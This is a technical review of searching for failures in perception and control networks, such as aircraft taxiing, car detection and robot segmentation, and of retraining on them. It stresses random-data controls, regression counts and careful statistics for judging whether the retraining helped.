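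The search found a way to force the plane more than 10 metres off the centreline with a limit of 0.028, but not with 0.027. The failure took 26 steps, which shows how much perception error a system can withstand before it fails. Replacing Marabou with the best of 5,000 random pixel patterns per step took about the same time but never pushed the plane more than 5 metres off the centreline, even with a limit of 0.035.

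The result at 0.027 doesn't prove that the plane is safe there, because the search over sequences is incomplete. For example, with a limit of 0.035, the two-action search found a failing sequence of 21 steps with a log-likelihood of −148. When the search could also choose no disturbance, that sequence was still available, but the search returned a less likely one, with 35 steps and a log-likelihood of −216.

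At 0.035, pushing constantly in one direction was not enough to force the plane off the taxiway. The search succeeded by pushing right first and then sharply left. This exposes a weakness in the region of uncertainty, which treats a classifier that is always wrong as the worst case. That may be reasonable for braking, but in steering, errors that change direction can do more harm than constant ones.

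Julian and colleagues traced the failure to the gaps between the dashes of the centreline. They repeated the disturbances from different starting points, and the plane reached the edge only when it crossed the centreline in a gap. This finding is useful even though the "most likely" failure depends on assuming that δ is normally distributed, and real cameras are unlikely to produce the exact pixel patterns that Marabou finds.

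### Learning from weaker versions

Search methods that learn from failures have little to learn from when failures are very rare. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes to stay upright, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Running the trained agent for another 300,000 episodes would produce only about three falls. They also had no robustness value, only a record of whether the agent fell, so they judged that cross-entropy sampling would not work well.

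They used records from earlier versions of the agent, which had failed much more often during training. On these records they trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the version of the agent. To search, they sampled many starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until the agent failed. The predictor only has to rank the conditions well, even if its probabilities are inaccurate.

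| Task | Random testing, median episodes to a failure | Failure predictor, median episodes | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The time savings were smaller but still large. For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

They also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often beat random testing, but it found no failures in one humanoid agent that could still fail. An agent may learn to handle the exact cases it failed on and still fail on others. Testing a retrained network only on old counterexamples could miss its remaining failures in the same way.

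The predictor can also help estimate a failure rate, which the yield of a directed search cannot do by itself. If the searcher draws condition x with probability density q(x) and the distribution of interest has density p(x), each failure is weighted by p(x)/q(x). The average over all tests is then an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, provided q covers every condition where failures can occur. In the humanoid task, getting within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time took 15,000 tests with this method and 510,000 with random testing. But if the predictor greatly underestimates the probability of some kind of failure, a limited number of tests will often miss it and the estimate will be too low.

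This depends on the final version failing in ways related to the earlier ones. A retraining loop automatically produces earlier versions, but each round is meant to remove the previous version's failures, so the remaining ones may be different. Uesato and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because their predictor still worked on driving agents trained with a form of adversarial training, but they did not test it on an object detector.

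### Diffusion models as searchers

Recent searches for failures often use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data step by step. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) used one in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* to generate errors in a car's measurements of another vehicle's position and speed at a crossroads. At each stage, they simulated the errors and trained the model on the 10% that came closest to causing a collision.

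In one of the four scenarios, 707 million random simulations produced 1,028 collisions, a yield of 0.000145%, which provided an unusually good standard for comparison. The diffusion model's yield was 21.34%, while cross-entropy sampling found no collisions. In another scenario, yield alone would have favoured cross-entropy sampling, at 1.30% compared with 0.48% for the diffusion model. But cross-entropy sampling kept finding similar failures, and its coverage, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much of the variety of real failures a method reproduces, was only 0.48, compared with 0.90 for the diffusion model.

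Diffusion models can have this problem too. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes an attempt to train one model on all four directions from which another car could arrive. Failures involving cars from the north were much more common and soon dominated the training data, and the model missed failures involving the other directions. Training a separate model for each direction avoided the problem.

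Other methods generate the camera image itself. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) start with a generated street scene and use the detector's gradients to adjust the image generator until the detector fails. Their method produced a failure in all 50 attempts on the YOLOv8 detector, compared with 72% for an earlier method that mutates and recombines the generator's noise. The new method needed about 6 detector evaluations per attempt instead of 232, but the time fell by only about a third, from 175 to 113 seconds, because each adjustment requires far more computation.

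Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, leave the vehicle in a picture unchanged and repaint its surroundings, for example by adding fog, snow or glare. They also use the detector's gradients, but only 6.58% of their images caused a failure. Their image comparison used 76 car pictures, and 5 out of 76 is 6.58%, so the figure may rest on only five failures.

### False counterexamples and missing hazards

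A generated image counts as a counterexample only if its label is right. The SqueezeDet generator always labels its images correctly, but a diffusion model may change the object while the search pushes the network towards a failure. Weissl and colleagues asked people whether generated images of animals and everyday objects still showed the intended class. The participants said yes for 79% of the images from the new method, 46% from the mutation method and 29% from a third method. In many of the remaining cases, the classifier may have been right to change its answer. Weissl and colleagues did not ask people to check the street scenes, so some of the YOLOv8 failures may not be real failures either.

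Scenes can be impossible even when their labels are right. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, describes reports of unrealistic images, videos whose frames do not fit together, and scenarios in which an adversarial vehicle hits other traffic before it reaches the car under test. Zarei and colleagues noticed uneven road markings and unnatural text or objects in some of their images. They found no significant difference between the images that caused failures and the rest in how similar they were to the original photographs, but if there were only five failures, the comparison could easily have missed a difference. An image can also be similar to the original photograph without being realistic.

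*ReactBench-AD* (2026) offers a better check. It inserts objects into camera images to test whether driving models react to a hazard in their path. A model may fail to react because the object looks too artificial to recognise. A separate, off-the-shelf detector found the object in 99.3% of the samples in which it was visible, so poor visibility is an unlikely explanation, but a driving model could still treat a visible object as an artefact. The benchmark therefore also tested some of the models on real stationary vehicles, and they failed to brake for those too.

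A search can also leave out a real hazard. Julian and colleagues mention skid marks and reflective puddles on real taxiways, but their search included neither, so we can learn little from it about how the plane would handle them. Fremont and colleagues initially varied the position and appearance of a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped it after experiments showed that it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. Those experiments tested one particular network, however. Retraining could produce a network that is sensitive to tyre marks, and a search that leaves them out would not detect this.

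## Choosing what to retrain on

Adding counterexamples to the training data is not always the best way to use them. In one TaxiNet experiment, adding images of the place where the network did worst lowered its overall success rate, while adding the same number of random images raised it.

The main options for the next training set are:

- Counterexamples alone. Training is short, but the set contains no examples of what the network already does well.
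- Counterexamples mixed with the old data, as in the SqueezeDet loop.
- Fresh data from the whole input space, generated without regard to the counterexamples.
- Data weighted towards a diagnosed failure mode. If a network fails where two runways cross, engineers generate more images of the crossing, including ones it handles correctly.

Engineers also choose which weights to start training from. *Fine-tuning* continues from the current network's weights, while training from scratch begins with random ones. Fine-tuning takes less compute, but it can overwrite what the network learned earlier.

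Finally, they choose how much to add. Training tries to minimise the average error over the training set. If new examples make up a share λ of the set, this average is

(1 − λ) · E_old + λ · E_new,

where E_old and E_new are the average errors on the old and new examples. In the first SqueezeDet round, λ ranged from 7% (120 added pictures) to 33% (750). Only about 1% of random pictures were counterexamples, so the largest share gave failures roughly 30 times their natural weight.

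### Counterexamples compared with ordinary augmentation

Dreossi and colleagues compared adding counterexamples with standard data augmentation. For one model, they altered half of the 1,500 training pictures by cropping 10–20% from each side, flipping some left to right and blurring them. For each of four other models, they added 750 counterexamples from a different searcher. They tested all five models on held-back counterexamples, using one test set per searcher and one mixed set. The table shows the average gains over the original model, in percentage points.

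| Added training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped, flipped and blurred pictures | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Random counterexamples | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Halton counterexamples | 16.0 | 13.3 |
| Random counterexamples with diversity constraint | 14.9 | 14.3 |
| Cross-entropy counterexamples | 16.1 | 6.2 |

(The paper's text puts the Halton recall gain at 14.57, but its individual scores average out to 13.3.)

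Counterexamples clearly beat ordinary augmentation here, but this doesn't show that training on failures helps. A cropped picture still shows the same cars on the same road, whereas every counterexample is a new picture. The experiment needed a control trained with 750 new random pictures, which would have taken little extra work. At a yield of 1%, finding 1,500 counterexamples means generating about 150,000 labelled pictures, and a random sample of them would have served as the control.

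The cross-entropy row shows the risk of retraining on concentrated failures. The model in that row had lower recall on four of the five test sets than the model trained on cropped, flipped and blurred pictures. Most of its average gain came from the fifth set, which the cross-entropy searcher had produced.

### TaxiNet with new training data

Fremont and colleagues tried several of these options on the same system. Boeing had given the Berkeley researchers a version of TaxiNet without telling them which images it was trained on, so that they would not know in advance where to look for gaps. (They later trained their own copy and repeated the experiments, and the published figures come from that copy.)

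They began with fresh data from the whole input space, sampling new positions, weather and times of day from the scenario they had used for testing and capturing one image for each sample. The training set size and training settings were unchanged, so neither can explain the improvement. A second version used Halton sampling to spread the samples more evenly.

Both versions handled every time of day and cloud type about equally well, so the early-morning and shadow failures disappeared without any images chosen to fix them. The runway crossing remained a problem, so for a third version the researchers changed how the images were distributed along the runway. They raised the share from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, which includes the crossing, from 20% to 50%. They also raised the share from the first 400 metres, another weak spot, from 20% to 35%, and cut the share from the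 rest of the runway from 60% to 15%.

| Training data | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Broad new set, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| Broad new set, Halton sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| Weighted towards the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement in the success rate came from the broad new set. This is weak evidence about counterexamples, because a network usually does better when its training data resemble its test data, and the new images came from the same scenario as the tests, while the original ones may not have.

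The difference between 82% and 83% is too small to mean much, because with about 4,000 runs per network, chance alone would typically shift the gap by about one percentage point. The difference in runs that left the runway is much larger, roughly 156 compared with 24. Halton sampling may have filled gaps that random sampling left, but Fremont and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so chance in training could also explain the difference.

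The weighted set helped at the crossing. The plane now rarely left the runway there, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. The third version did worse than the other two over the rest of the runway, but its overall score was higher because it gained more at the weak spots than it lost elsewhere.

### The random-data control

Fremont and colleagues also tried the more usual approach of adding to the existing data. They took the 82% network, enlarged its training and validation sets by 20%, and trained it for another 20 epochs. They did this with three kinds of added image:

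| Added images | Runs meeting the requirement |
|---|---|
| Random images from the whole scenario | 85% |
| Images from the failure distribution learned by the cross-entropy sampler | 82% |
| Images of the runway crossing | 73% |

The network scored three percentage points lower after retraining on the failure images than after retraining on random images. Without the random-image results in the first row, the failure images might have seemed to have no effect. Retraining on the crossing images left the network twelve points below the random-image result and nine points below its score before retraining.

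Fremont and colleagues attribute the gain in the first row to the larger training set. The 20 extra epochs may also have contributed, and training a fourth network for longer on the old data alone would have shown how much. Overall, they got no better results from adding data in this way than from generating a larger training set and training from scratch.

### Why concentrated failures can hurt

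One explanation is distribution shift, meaning that the training data no longer have the same mix as the inputs on which the network must perform. Let wᵢ be the share of inputs that fall under condition i and rᵢ the failure rate there. The overall failure rate is

Σ wᵢ · rᵢ.

Suppose images of a crossing make up 10% of inputs and the network fails on half of those images. Fixing all of these failures lowers the overall failure rate by five points. But if the failure rate on the other 90% of inputs rises by six points, that adds 5.4 points to the overall rate, so the network is worse overall. Adding images of the crossing to the training set gives it more weight in training, but it still makes up only 10% of the test inputs.

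A network may also lack the capacity to do well on all inputs. A small network has to trade accuracy on the old examples against accuracy on the new ones, and their proportions in the training set determine which errors remain. The proportions matter less if the network is large enough to fit both.

Fine-tuning can also make the network forget what it learned earlier, especially when many of the new examples are similar to each other. Including the old data in the training set reduces this risk but does not remove it.

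The TaxiNet figures allow a rough check on these explanations. The added crossing images came from a 200-metre stretch, a tenth of the test area. After the addition, that stretch supplied (0.1 + 0.2) / 1.2 = 25% of the training images. It also supplied about 25% of the weighted set that produced the 86% network, since it is half of a range that received 50% of those images. With about the same share of crossing images, the network trained on the weighted set reached 86%, while the one trained with the added images fell to 73%.

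So neither the share of crossing images nor a lack of capacity can fully explain the result. The networks also differed in other ways: one started from existing weights, the other saw more of the runway's first 400 metres, and they used different validation sets. Forgetting during fine-tuning seems the most likely cause and the one to measure next, but chance variation in training could also have a large effect. The cross-entropy sampler also drew most of its images from around the crossing, yet its network scored 82%.

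Some failures may be poor training data. At the crossing, neither the centreline nor the edge markings of the plane's own runway are visible, so an image may contain little information about the plane's position. Training more heavily on such images can lead a network to memorise accidental details.

*Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for images that a network is slow to learn. In its simplified model, each image contains a useful feature and some random noise. Putting k copies of an image in the training set strengthens both the feature and that image's noise k times. If a diffusion model instead generates k variants that keep the feature and change the noise, training on them strengthens the feature without strengthening any particular noise. The paper's experiments were consistent with this. Repeating hard images more than once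 harmed accuracy, whereas adding up to five times as many synthetic variants still improved it.

### Evidence that targeted data helps

Nguyen and colleagues also found that augmenting only the 30–40% of images that the network learned late worked better than augmenting all of them. Accuracy rose by up to 2.8% on standard image-classification benchmarks. However, they selected images by how the network behaved early in training, so many of these images may not be counterexamples to the finished network.

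AdaVision is closer to the retraining loop. People use this tool to look for groups of images that a vision model gets wrong, such as bananas on kitchen countertops. The user describes a group in words, the tool retrieves matching images from a collection of five billion, and the user marks some of the model's answers as right or wrong. The tool then searches for more images like the failures.

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a large image classifier, ViT-H/14, to fix its failures. They used 600 images, 20 from each of 30 failure-prone groups covering six object categories. As a control, they fine-tuned the classifier on 600 images retrieved with generic descriptions of the same objects.

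| Test images | Before | 600 generic images | 600 targeted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the 30 groups | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The same groups, images from Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 19 control groups | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, the original benchmark | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

The control groups contained objects that the classifier might get wrong after retraining. For example, it had mistaken lemons next to tea for consommé, so Gao and colleagues checked that it could still recognise consommé.

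This is good evidence for targeting, but a simple before-and-after comparison without the control would have overstated its effect. Generic images alone produced 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained on new images from the 30 groups. Yet the classifier already got nearly all generic images right, with a failure rate of 1.33% on images retrieved with plain descriptions of the six objects. One possible reason for the gain is that all 600 images had one of only six labels, which may have made the classifier more likely to choose those labels in doubtful cases.

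The AdaVision and TaxiNet results are broadly compatible. Gao and colleagues found the large benefit on the groups they had targeted, while overall ImageNet accuracy did not change. Fremont and colleagues report the success rate over the whole runway. A team that must fix a known dangerous failure would reasonably care more about results on the targeted groups, provided it also checks for damage elsewhere. Gao and colleagues did only one round, and they warn that smaller models may be more prone to forgetting.

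In *SafeFix*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested targeted retraining on a classifier that judges whether people in photographs are wearing lipstick. They looked for attributes that were rare and associated with low accuracy, such as red hair, and used a diffusion model to add them to training photographs. A vision-language model then discarded failed edits. Adding 1,000 of the remaining images to 80,000 real ones raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network from 90.68% to 91.69%. Adding 1,000 generic synthetic images instead raised it to 90.87%.

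The generic images came from a text prompt and were not filtered, so they are not a clean random-data control. When Xu and colleagues targeted the rare attributes with text prompts alone, ResNet-18 reached only 90.93%, so better images may account for most of its gain. With another network, ViT-B/16, however, targeted prompts reached 87.60%, compared with 85.65% for generic ones.

Xu and colleagues also ran a control on a third network, CLIP, using the same generation method throughout. Yellow hair was a diagnosed failure mode for CLIP, while red hair was rare but not a problem. Adding images of yellow-haired people raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 points. Adding images of red-haired people lowered accuracy on that group by 0.81 points, a drop of at most about eight photographs. The 5.14-point gain may be somewhat inflated, because the same validation photographs were used to find the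 weak groups and to measure the improvement.

*Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026) reports results less favourable to targeting. Sarkar trained a classifier on 30,000 pictures of simple shapes with two deliberate flaws: each shape always appeared in its own horizontal positions, and most orientations were missing. A statistical test detected both flaws, and adding 3,000 pictures aimed at them raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%. The same number of random pictures raised it to 82.4%, and another broad sampling method raised it to 85.1%.

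Sarkar calls the two broad methods "oracle references" because they draw on the full, balanced data set. The label is fair if balanced data are normally unavailable. But anyone with an image generator can sample its whole input space, so these methods are the natural baselines for the retraining loop. They do have an advantage in this test, because the test images were balanced in the same way.

Correcting one weakness can also expose another. In a second experiment, Sarkar penalized a segmentation network for reacting to the background and the direction of the light. Its sensitivity to both fell, but a measure of its sensitivity to camera angle rose from 2.2 to 134.5. This measure, an F-statistic, divides the variation in error between camera angles by the variation within them. The network was nearly perfect by then, so even a large ratio could reflect tiny errors.

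### How much to add and where to start

Adding targeted data soon stops helping. In the lipstick experiment, ResNet-18 scored 91.69% with 1,000 added images, 91.38% with 5,000 and 91.71% with 10,000. Xu and colleagues suggest that the synthetic images may have become too similar to one another.

Dreossi and colleagues found that 250 pictures chosen using an error table worked about as well as 750 counterexamples from the other searchers. They credit the error table, but in the first round of their loop, 255 random counterexamples also did about as well as 750, which suggests that about 250 may be enough without it. No study here establishes the best share of counterexamples to use, and it probably depends on the network and the failure mode. Trying several shares, with a random-data control for each, is safer.

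*iTeach* (Jaykumar P, Salvato and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on where to start. The system it describes improves a robot's ability to pick out separate objects in a cluttered scene. A person wearing a mixed-reality headset sees the robot's predictions laid over the real objects. When the robot gets a scene wrong, the person moves the objects apart while a camera records, then labels the last frame by gaze and voice. Software carries the labels back through the video, so about 20 seconds of work yields 150 to 300 labelled frames.

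They trained one model from scratch on these videos alone and fine-tuned an existing model on them. The scores below combine several measures of how well the predicted outlines match the real objects, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | OCID | OSD | RobotPushing | New cluttered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 86.7 | 76.4 | 83.4 | 29.3 |
| From scratch, new videos only | 76.5 | 69.7 | 80.6 | 58.3 |
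| Existing model, fine-tuned on new videos | 87.6 | 77.5 | 87.8 | 67.8 |

Fine-tuning performed best on all four data sets, including the three older benchmarks, where forgetting would have shown up. This is a strong argument against training from scratch on failure data alone, but it does not show that fine-tuning beats training from scratch on the old and new data together, which is how Xu and colleagues trained their lipstick classifiers.

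### Keeping the better model

Retraining can make a network worse, so it makes sense to compare the new network with the old one before replacing it. In every round, iTeach fine-tunes the current model on all the data collected so far, then scores the old and new models on held-out scenes. The robot then uses the model with the higher score. Jaykumar P and colleagues write that with this rule the model "improves or stays the same, never gets worse".

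The score rose from 26.1 to 78.5 over four rounds, fell to 72.7 in the fifth, and reached 80.3 in the sixth with more scenes. Under the rule, the robot should have kept the fourth-round model until the sixth round. In the TaxiNet experiment, the same rule would have rejected the 73% network.

"Never gets worse" holds only for the score on the scenes used for the comparison. The 902 test images came from just three scenes, so a model could improve on those and get worse in most other rooms. The average score can also rise while one kind of object becomes harder for the robot to see. A stricter rule would require the candidate to do no worse on any important failure mode, but it would reject more candidates because of chance differences.

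Jaykumar P and colleagues acknowledge that they used the test data to select models, so the winning scores tend to be slightly too high. Testing the selected model on a separate set of scenes would avoid this. On a deployed robot without labelled test scenes, the person in the headset has to judge by eye which model is better.

The forgetting check is also incomplete, because the models in the table above come from a separate, longer training run, not from the loop. The loop's best model scored 80.7 on the cluttered scenes, but Jaykumar P and colleagues do not report its scores on the three older benchmarks.

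## Reading accuracy from round to round

iTeach's rule of keeping whichever model scores higher depends entirely on the score. One round of retraining can fix the newest failures, bring back some old ones, and make no difference to the inputs the system will meet in use. A single accuracy figure hides this, so anyone running the loop needs several.

### Four scores to keep

- Accuracy on an untouched sample from the operating distribution. Only this score estimates how often the deployed system will fail, and only if nobody trains on the sample, searches it for failures or uses it to choose between models.
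- Accuracy on the held-back counterexamples from each earlier round, with a separate figure for each. A drop suggests that the network is forgetting earlier repairs.
- Accuracy on the newest held-back counterexamples, before and after retraining. The difference shows whether the network now handles the kind of failure that the search has just found.
- The number of regressions between the old network and the new one.

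*Adversarial VQA* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2021) gives similar advice for visual question answering, in which a model answers written questions about a picture. It recommends reporting accuracy both on ordinary questions and on questions that people wrote to fool a model, since neither set can replace the other.

Measured accuracy can depend on how the test states are chosen. In *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018) trained small networks to predict whether a machine in a given state, such as a quadcopter at a certain height and speed, could reach an unsafe state within a set time. The inputs were numbers, not images. For a model of a car's powertrain, accuracy was 96.68% on states drawn uniformly from the whole space. On states the powertrain was likely to reach in operation, it was 100%. The second figure is for a different network, which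 was trained with half of its data drawn from those likely states. Even so, most of the errors in the uniform test were probably on states that seldom occur. For a cruise controller, the same change lowered accuracy from 99.95% to 99.14%.

The operating sample also has to grow as the network improves. Suppose that a fraction p of inputs fail and that one round halves this fraction. If each network runs on its own n random images, chance alone makes the difference between the two measured rates vary with a standard deviation of about √(1.5p/n). The real drop, p/2, is twice as large as this only when n is at least

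24/p.

That means 2,400 images at a failure rate of 1% and 24,000 at 0.1%. A test set that was large enough in round one may be too small to show real progress in round four, and the resulting flat curve will look like diminishing returns.

### Counting regressions

Running both networks on the same n images reduces this noise and reveals the regressions. Let b be the number of images that the old network gets wrong and the new one gets right, and c the number that the old network gets right and the new one gets wrong. Accuracy changes by (b − c)/n.

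Suppose it rises by 0.2 points on 10,000 images, a net gain of 20. The new network may have fixed 20 images and broken none, or fixed 120 and broken 100. McNemar's test distinguishes these cases with the statistic

(b − c)² / (b + c),

which exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time if the two networks are equally good. With 20 fixed and none broken, the statistic is 20, which is strong evidence of an improvement. With 120 fixed and 100 broken, it is 1.8, which is weak evidence.

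The 100 broken images may be harmless noise if they are spread over many conditions, but if they all show wet roads at night, the new network has a failure mode that the old one lacked. The published scores for the car detector are averages, so we can't tell from them how many images retraining fixed and how many it broke.

Some regressions would occur even if the team retrained the network without adding data. The team can get a baseline count of these by retraining on the old data from a different random start and comparing the result with the old network.

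### Why the newest counterexamples score so low

The search for counterexamples keeps only inputs on which the current network fails. The network therefore scores badly on the newest set of counterexamples no matter how rarely it fails overall, as with the car detector.

Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, measured how far this effect is specific to the network that the searcher targeted. They asked crowd workers to question a leading model about photographs until it gave a wrong answer. Other workers checked the failures and wrote reference answers. The model had an accuracy of 73.56% on ordinary questions and 10.33% on the new ones. (On questions for which all the reference answers agreed, it scored about 0.1%, so most of the 10% probably reflects disagreement between people.)

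Sheng and colleagues then tested a second copy of the model with the same architecture but a different random seed. It did slightly worse on ordinary questions, at 71.36%, but scored 26.64% on the counterexamples. No searcher had targeted this copy, and it had not trained on any of the counterexamples. If a team had retrained the original model on half of the counterexamples and the model had then scored 26% on the other half, the team might have credited the 16-point gain to the new data. A change of seed could have produced the same gain.

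Model selection may also explain part of the gap, because Sheng and colleagues used a validation set of adversarial questions to select every model except the one that the workers had questioned. Either way, a gain on the newest set means little without a control.

The second copy still did badly, and so did the other models that combined pictures and text, with scores between 25% and 34%, so most of the failures were common to this generation of models. On yes/no questions, the second copy scored 53%, below the 62% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. Selection probably explains this too. When a model gets a yes/no question wrong, the correct answer is the opposite one, so any model that tends to agree with it will also do badly.

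Some reported failures are not real. The workers claimed to have fooled the model in 43.7% of their attempts, but the checkers confirmed this in only 37.7%, so false claims made up 6% of all attempts and about 14% of the claims. The share of claims that are false can grow as the model improves. If workers kept making false claims in 6% of attempts but fooled a better model in only 6%, half of their claims would be false. Checking labels therefore matters more in later rounds. *RePair* uses a language model to screen the failures it mines, and human annotators judged about 90% of the accepted ones to be genuine.

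Scores on the newest set are also hard to compare between rounds, because both the network and the test have changed. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a three-round project in which people wrote sentences to fool language models, reports that the models became more robust while the test sets became harder with each round. A network may therefore be improving steadily even if its score on the newest set stays flat.

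### Choosing models on the test set

Choosing a model on a test set tends to inflate the winner's score, as in the iTeach experiment, and a simple case gives a sense of how much. Suppose four candidates each have a true accuracy of 95%, and the team tests them on 750 pictures. Each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 750) ≈ 0.8 percentage points.

The highest of four such scores is on average about 0.8 points too high, and the highest of 20 is about 1.5 points too high. These figures assume that the candidates make independent errors. Networks from the same loop tend to fail on many of the same pictures, which makes the inflation smaller. But each round adds candidates, and late rounds often gain only a few tenths of a point, so even small inflation could account for the whole gain.

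A similar problem arises if the team studies test-set failures to decide where to search next. The network has not trained on the test pictures, but the next training set will contain pictures like them, so the score will no longer measure accuracy on inputs the team has not looked at.

A team can avoid both problems by using separate data for training, validation and testing. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, did this in a 20-round experiment on language. They held back 50 validation examples from each round to decide when to stop training. They reported their main results on 979 other examples, which researchers had written without a model to fool.

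A team with an image generator can easily draw a fresh test sample each round and run both the old and the new network on it. Labelled road photographs cost much more, so a team that relies on them may have to reuse some for choosing models and leave the rest unused until the end.

### Detectors and image-text retrieval

*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) describes one of the best-known early detectors, which finds people in photographs. One round of hard-negative mining, which adds the detector's false alarms to its training data, improved performance by 5% at a rate of one false positive per 10,000 image windows. Dalal and Triggs write that additional rounds "make little difference", and they did not use them.

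They also built a stronger detector with a kernel method, which can draw curved boundaries between the classes. Its own false alarms were too few to improve it much, so they trained it on the simpler detector's false alarms.

Accuracy can level off from round to round for either of these reasons, but the remedies differ. A simple detector may still produce plenty of false alarms but be unable to learn from more of them, so a more flexible model should help. A strong detector may run out of failures in the available photographs, so the search needs more photographs. Dalal and Triggs do not explain why further rounds made little difference to their simpler detector, but it used a linear classifier, which has limited room to adapt.

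The gains in *RePair* also shrank in both directions of retrieval. The table adds the score without synthetic examples and the results for finding pictures from captions. Accuracy here is the share of queries for which the model ranked a correct match first.

| Stage | New examples | Finding captions | Finding pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthetic examples | | 60.54% | 44.15% |
| Initial round | 107,000 | 62.64% | 46.11% |
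| Iteration 1 | 32,800 | 63.02% | 46.32% |
| Iteration 2 | 14,800 | 63.11% | 46.40% |

Examples for one direction also improve the other, so it makes sense to compare each gain with the total number of new examples. For finding captions, the gain per thousand examples fell from 0.020 points to 0.012 and then 0.006. For finding pictures, it fell from 0.018 to 0.006 and then 0.005, with nearly all of the decline between the first and second rounds.

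The last gains are tiny, since 0.09 points corresponds to four or five of the 5,000 pictures in the standard test set. *RePair* gives no error bars for these iterations, and a repeated training run could easily change the result by more than 0.09 points. The number of new examples fell by more than half in each direction, which is harder to attribute to chance.

*RePair* included a control for its first round. With the same budget, starting from arbitrary examples instead of the model's failures gave 60.54% for finding captions and 43.69% for finding pictures, no better than using no synthetic examples. This result is more favourable to targeting than the TaxiNet control, but the arbitrary starting points may have produced poor synthetic examples, whereas every random TaxiNet image was a valid view of the runway. The later rounds had no such control, so it is unclear whether the model's newest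 failures were still better starting points than arbitrary examples.

### A loop that sometimes ran out of failures

Phan and colleagues could use a simulator or a formal checker to determine whether any given state was dangerous, an advantage that perception engineers lack. They cared most about false negatives, which are dangerous states that the network labelled safe. In each iteration, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising candidates, to search for states where the network's prediction differed most from the truth. They retrained the network on the false negatives and stopped when the search found none.

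Retraining on counterexamples worked for models of a neuron, a quadcopter and a helicopter. Within 5 to 10 iterations, the number of false negatives found fell from hundreds or thousands to zero, while false positives increased slightly. Random testing would have provided far fewer examples to learn from, since the quadcopter network had false negatives on only about 4 of 10,000 random test states before retraining.

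For the powertrain network, by contrast, the search kept finding about 70 false negatives per iteration, and Phan and colleagues ran 150 iterations. The table gives their error rates as counts per 10,000 test states.

| Powertrain network | False negatives | False positives | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 33 | 48 | 81 |
| After 150 iterations | 15 | 289 | 304 |

The loop removed more than half of the false negatives but made the network wrong nearly four times as often. Each avoided false negative came with about 13 extra false positives. This may be acceptable if a false negative means a destroyed engine and a false positive only a brief warning. But someone who tracked only false negatives would have seen slow, steady progress and missed the rise in false positives.

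The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 and by default labels a state dangerous if the number is at least 0.5. Lowering this threshold to 0.34 also made the network more cautious, without any retraining. It reduced false negatives from 33 to 21 per 10,000 and accuracy by 0.1 points, which is roughly two extra false positives for each avoided false negative. A still lower threshold might have matched the loop's 15 false negatives per 10,000 with fewer false positives than the loop produced. When retraining reduces one kind of error and increases the other, a threshold change is therefore a useful second control, alongside random data.

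Phan and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their loop eventually removes all false negatives with high probability. Two of these assumptions are that the network correctly labels every dangerous state in its training data and that the searcher always finds a false negative if one exists. A search that finds nothing cannot confirm the second assumption, so the three successful runs may have left some false negatives behind. In the powertrain run, the network may have been too small to fit the data. It had 30 hidden neurons, and Phan and colleagues describe the powertrain's dynamics as highly nonlinear.

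### People as searchers

Human testers can invent kinds of failure that a generator's settings do not cover. The longest experiment with human testers ran for 20 rounds, and stopping after four would have led to the opposite conclusion.

Wallace and colleagues used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a given text. They chose ten paragraphs and asked three separate groups of crowd workers to write sentences about them. The first group wrote without seeing a model. The second saw the predictions of a fixed model and received a bonus for fooling it. The third did the same with a model that they retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round. The first group serves as a control without a search for errors, and the second as a control without retraining.

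For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate on the researchers' test set. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial sentences kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences from the group with the updated model was the most accurate, at 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The probability of so large a difference arising by chance was below 1% by McNemar's test.

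After other workers had checked the labels, the winning group had the fewest examples left (6,911, compared with 7,684 ordinary ones), so the number of examples does not explain the result. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a small set of varied, difficult examples is hard to learn from but that a large one covers more of the task. The adversarial sentences were longer, more varied and more complex, and they contained fewer shortcuts. A model that saw the sentence without the paragraph guessed the right label for 75.4% of ordinary sentences and 69.7% of those from the group with the updated model.

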